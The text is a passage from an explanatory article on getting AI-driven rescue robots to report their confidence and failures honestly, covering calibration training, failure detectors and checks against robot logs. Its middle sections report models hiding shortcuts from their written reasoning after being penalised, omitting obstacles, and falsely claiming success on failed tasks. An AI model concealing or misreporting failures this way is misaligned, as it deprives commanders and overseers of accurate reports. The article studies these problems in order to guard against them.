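With an accurate confidence figure, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The fuse box earns 0, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with an accurate figure. Some other proper scoring rules would leave the loophole open. With a logarithmic penalty, which is much harsher on confident mistakes, the 60% answer would earn about −0.07, less than the 0 the fuse box would still earn.

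### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, science and maths.

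| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward that includes the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

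On unfamiliar questions, ordinary training made the model's calibration worse, while the new reward cut its calibration error to about half of the untrained model's. But the remaining error, an average of 21 percentage points, would still be too large for a commander to rely on "six in ten". Damani and colleagues acknowledge that error on unfamiliar tasks is often high, and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. A burning building would probably differ more from the training data than a new set of written questions does.

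The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its doubts before giving a figure reduced its error on unfamiliar questions only from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.26 without this reasoning and 0.21 with it. But the reasoning made its answers about two-thirds longer, which could delay a robot's report.

Several papers build on this work. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a similar model on trivia and tests it on unfamiliar maths problems. The calibration error of a comparison model, trained with a Brier-only reward, appears to have roughly doubled on the maths, from about 16 to 33 percentage points. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it gives at the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful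 Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method works across different models and tasks. All these papers train models to answer questions, so they don't show how well a robot would report what happened during a long search.

### Errors the model can't detect

A well-calibrated model's confidence may still be a poor guide to which of its answers are right. After a model was trained with Damani and colleagues' method, its calibration error on familiar questions was only 0.03. But a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

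In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulate a model that withholds its doubtful answers. The model is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time, and it is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 71% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5%, it has to discard 52% of its right answers. Even if that 71% rose to 85%, the top of the range they found in published studies, the model would discard about 28%. A rescue robot that behaved like this would leave many real casualties unreported to avoid false alarms.

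Yona and colleagues, from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, instead propose "faithful uncertainty", in which a model's wording matches its internal doubt. The model should say "I'm confident" if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and "I'm unsure" if it might give a conflicting one. This should be easier to train than perfect accuracy, because it depends only on the model's internal state. But a faithful report can still be wrong. For example, if the thermal camera sends an old image marked "ok", the model might report "no heat found" every time it is asked.

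Teaching this by example is also difficult. An example that teaches a model to answer "I don't know" becomes misleading once the model has learned the fact. A model may also learn to hedge whenever a certain topic comes up, whether or not it is uncertain. If a robot put "possible" before every casualty report, the commander couldn't tell which ones to doubt.

OpenAI's "confessions" training targets failures more directly. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, and rewarded that report only for honesty. According to Yona and colleagues, models learned to confess to intentional violations but not to hallucinations, presumably because a model can't confess to an error it can't detect. A confession might therefore reveal a camera error that the model had left out of its report, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the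 model had mistaken an old image for a new one.

How a model expresses its confidence also matters. *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* (2025) tested 80 models on difficult questions and compared confidence expressed in words, confidence stated as numbers, and the probabilities that models assigned to the text of their answers. Confidence expressed in words was the best calibrated and best separated right answers from wrong ones. More accurate models didn't necessarily have more reliable confidence.

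This is awkward for radio messages, because people interpret numbers more consistently than words. Developers could have the robot choose from a fixed list of phrases, measure how often findings reported with each phrase prove right, and send that figure to the commander. They would need to test the exact version of the model that the robot runs, because in the comparison, compressing a model also affected its confidence estimates.

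### When training makes reports worse

Penalising bad behaviour can teach a model to stop mentioning it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning. A robot penalised for writing "camera failed, guessing from the last image" might likewise keep guessing but stop reporting it.

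Newer models aren't always more honest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

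Repeating the same training can produce models that differ in how honestly they report failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned from examples to admit failed attempts, but this training rewarded it only for solving the puzzle. They repeated the training 20 times. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted 26% to 90% of their failures and falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of them.

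Very small differences could cause this. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, the share of failures that were admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. The range was narrower in smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families, so the problem isn't universal. But a fire service couldn't assume that a retrained model would report failures the way the previous version did, even if it performed tasks equally well.

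Feng and colleagues roughly halved the variation between runs by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles, but the small model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a larger model, the share of failures in which it falsely claimed success fell from 27% to 14%.

The researchers also tested a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the training specified when to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in each question specified whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. That is a good reason to give a robot an explicit rule for when to report a sensor failure, instead of hoping that honest reporting survives training for other goals.

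### Models that move the robot

A robot may also use a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements. A robot using such a model might push open a door without producing any text about it, so other software has to estimate whether the attempt is likely to succeed.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the confidence of four such models in simulated household tasks by averaging the probabilities they gave to their chosen movements. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or worsened. This confidence concerns the next movement, so it can stay high after the arm has knocked over the bottle it was supposed to move. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut calibration error by up to about 40%. Zollo and Zemel used only simulation because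 enough trials with real robots would have cost too much.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) bases confidence on how closely the model's internal state resembles those in successful demonstrations. It gives each moment in those demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s, then learns to predict the list from the internal state. If similar states occur n times, the prediction averages their lists, so the random values partly cancel out and the prediction's average squared value is about 1/n. This number is therefore smaller for more familiar states. *VLAConf* then uses labelled successes and failures to turn it into a probability.

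In simulation, tasks succeeded more often when an expert took over whenever the robot's confidence was low than when nobody intervened. But the method assumes that familiar situations usually go well. A door blocked from the other side looks just like one that will open, so a robot's confidence might not fall until it pushes the door.

Other researchers train software to recognise failures as they happen. *SAFE* (2025) uses a model's internal state to detect failures, including on tasks that were not in the detector's training data. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alert if either of two detectors finds a problem. Each detector worked well on some of six real-world tasks, but only the combination worked well on nearly all of them. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating such detectors with deliberately altered examples makes them more reliable when conditions change. A rescue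 robot could pass alerts such as "door attempt probably failed" to the language model that writes its report.

The language model can also use information about how reliable each sensor is. Sobczak, Kelesoglu and Domańska (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Reasoning*, gave a model a list of detected objects, with the confidence of each detection, the uncertainty about the object's position and the reliability of details such as colour. The model made better decisions under medium and high uncertainty than a version that ignored this information, and it showed fewer dangerous behaviours caused by overconfidence. For the corridor, the list might include "warm shape, person 60%, position within two metres".

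Developers can also estimate confidence without retraining the model that plans the task. Yin and colleagues' system uses small networks, trained on past outcomes, to estimate how often such plans succeed. The networks' input is a language model's internal representation of the task and plan, so the estimate doesn't depend on how confident the plan sounds.

### Checking the model from outside

Independent software can check a model's decisions against other evidence before the robot acts on them. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues built such a check, which they call a "cognition envelope", for drones searching for missing people (*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, 2026).

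When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a hat, a language model describes it, judges whether it is relevant and suggests where to search next. Separate software maps where the missing person could be, based on how far they could have walked and features that tend to attract lost people, such as trails. It then compares the suggested area with other areas. The envelope accepts the suggestion if the area ranks high enough and its probability is close enough to that of the best area. It sends borderline suggestions to a human and rejects the rest. A second check limits the time and battery power a search can use.

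In 350 simulated tests, the researchers placed some clues where the missing person could plausibly have been and others much further away:

| Clue location | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote area | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures come from maps that the software hadn't updated with the new clue. When it did update them, it accepted more suggestions in both groups. That makes sense if the clue is real, but the software updates the map only after the language model has classified the clue as relevant. If that classification is wrong, the update could shift the map towards the model's own suggestion, making the check less independent than it seems.

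The tests also measured only how the envelope sorted suggestions, not whether it helped find anyone. The check took from about three seconds to a minute, depending on the size of the area. That is probably fast enough for a search on a mountain but could be too slow in a fire.

Another way to check advice is to compare it with past searches, as Tan, Kurfess and colleagues did with about 12,000 of them in *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support*. In one example, a model predicts with 85% confidence that a missing person with dementia is in mountainous terrain. Only 8% of 1,247 comparable people were found in such terrain, so the software flags the prediction for human review.

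Of the predictions that the software accepted, 71.0% were right, compared with 51.6% of all predictions. But it accepted only 46.3% of them, and about 41% of those it rejected were right. A search team that discarded every rejected prediction could therefore miss someone who had behaved unusually. Tan and colleagues also used simulated predictions instead of output from a working system.

Filtering predictions by their confidence scores was almost useless. Most scores were between 75% and 95%, whether or not the prediction was right. When Tan and colleagues accepted only predictions with at least 90% confidence, 53.9% of those predictions were right.

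Neither system checks whether a robot has described its own search truthfully. For that, software could fill in the factual parts of the report directly from the robot's records:

| Part of the report | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Second floor, corridor far end" | Robot's map at the time of the sighting |
| "Confidence six in ten" | Detector score after calibration |
| "Three rooms unsearched" | Record of where the camera pointed |
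| "Thermal camera failed 14:22" | Sensor monitor |
| "Person may be trapped under shelf" | Language model's interpretation of the image |

The language model could add the last line but couldn't change or delete the others. If it wrote "second floor searched" when the record showed three unsearched rooms, the software could block the phrase. This would prevent many invented values and concealed failures, but it depends on accurate records. If the camera sends an old image marked "ok", or smoke causes the robot to misjudge its position, the report will repeat the error. A fixed form might also have no field for something unexpected, such as a voice behind a wall, so the robot still needs a way to report it in free text.

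### Training or checking?

For facts that the robot's software can record, checking the model's reports against the log should take priority over training the model to report honestly. The check doesn't depend on the model's honesty, and engineers can test it separately. It would also make differences between training runs matter less. In Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of their failures. If the check caught nine in ten of those claims, the range would fall to 0.9% to 2.8%. It would still miss any failure that the log recorded as a success.

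Training is more useful for questions that can't be resolved for certain from the log, such as whether a blurred shape is a person or which door an officer meant. Better training should also reduce how often the check finds a contradiction, which would lower the risk of alarm fatigue.

Developers should be careful about training a model to satisfy the check. Google's experience suggests that the model might learn to avoid wording that triggers the check without reporting more truthfully. It would be safer to use some checks only for testing.

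### What a test on rescue robots would need

A useful test would compare an ordinary language model with one trained to report its confidence, with each writing reports both with and without a check against the log. Researchers could first replay the same recorded missions to all four combinations, so that differences in smoke or route don't affect the comparison. The recordings should include buildings and smoke conditions not seen in training, and sensor failures that occur with and without a warning.

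The researchers could use the Brier score to grade findings that include a confidence figure. They could also count false success reports, unmentioned failures, and true findings that the check blocked. The last count matters because a system could avoid false reports by reporting almost nothing.

The test would need many findings. If a robot gives 25 findings at 60% confidence, its measured accuracy could be off by 20 percentage points in either direction by chance. With 100 findings, the margin is still about 10 points. Recorded missions can supply this many findings much more cheaply than live burns.

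Researchers should also measure what people understand from a robot's reports. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) proposes saving language models' outputs for later analysis and asking people how clear and how uncertain the outputs seem. For a rescue robot, those people should include incident commanders who hear the reports over a noisy radio.

The system that does best should then go through live drills in smoke. The supplier should repeat the training several times and test each resulting model, because one good result could be luck. After every model update, the fire service should repeat at least the recorded missions before sending the robot to another fire.
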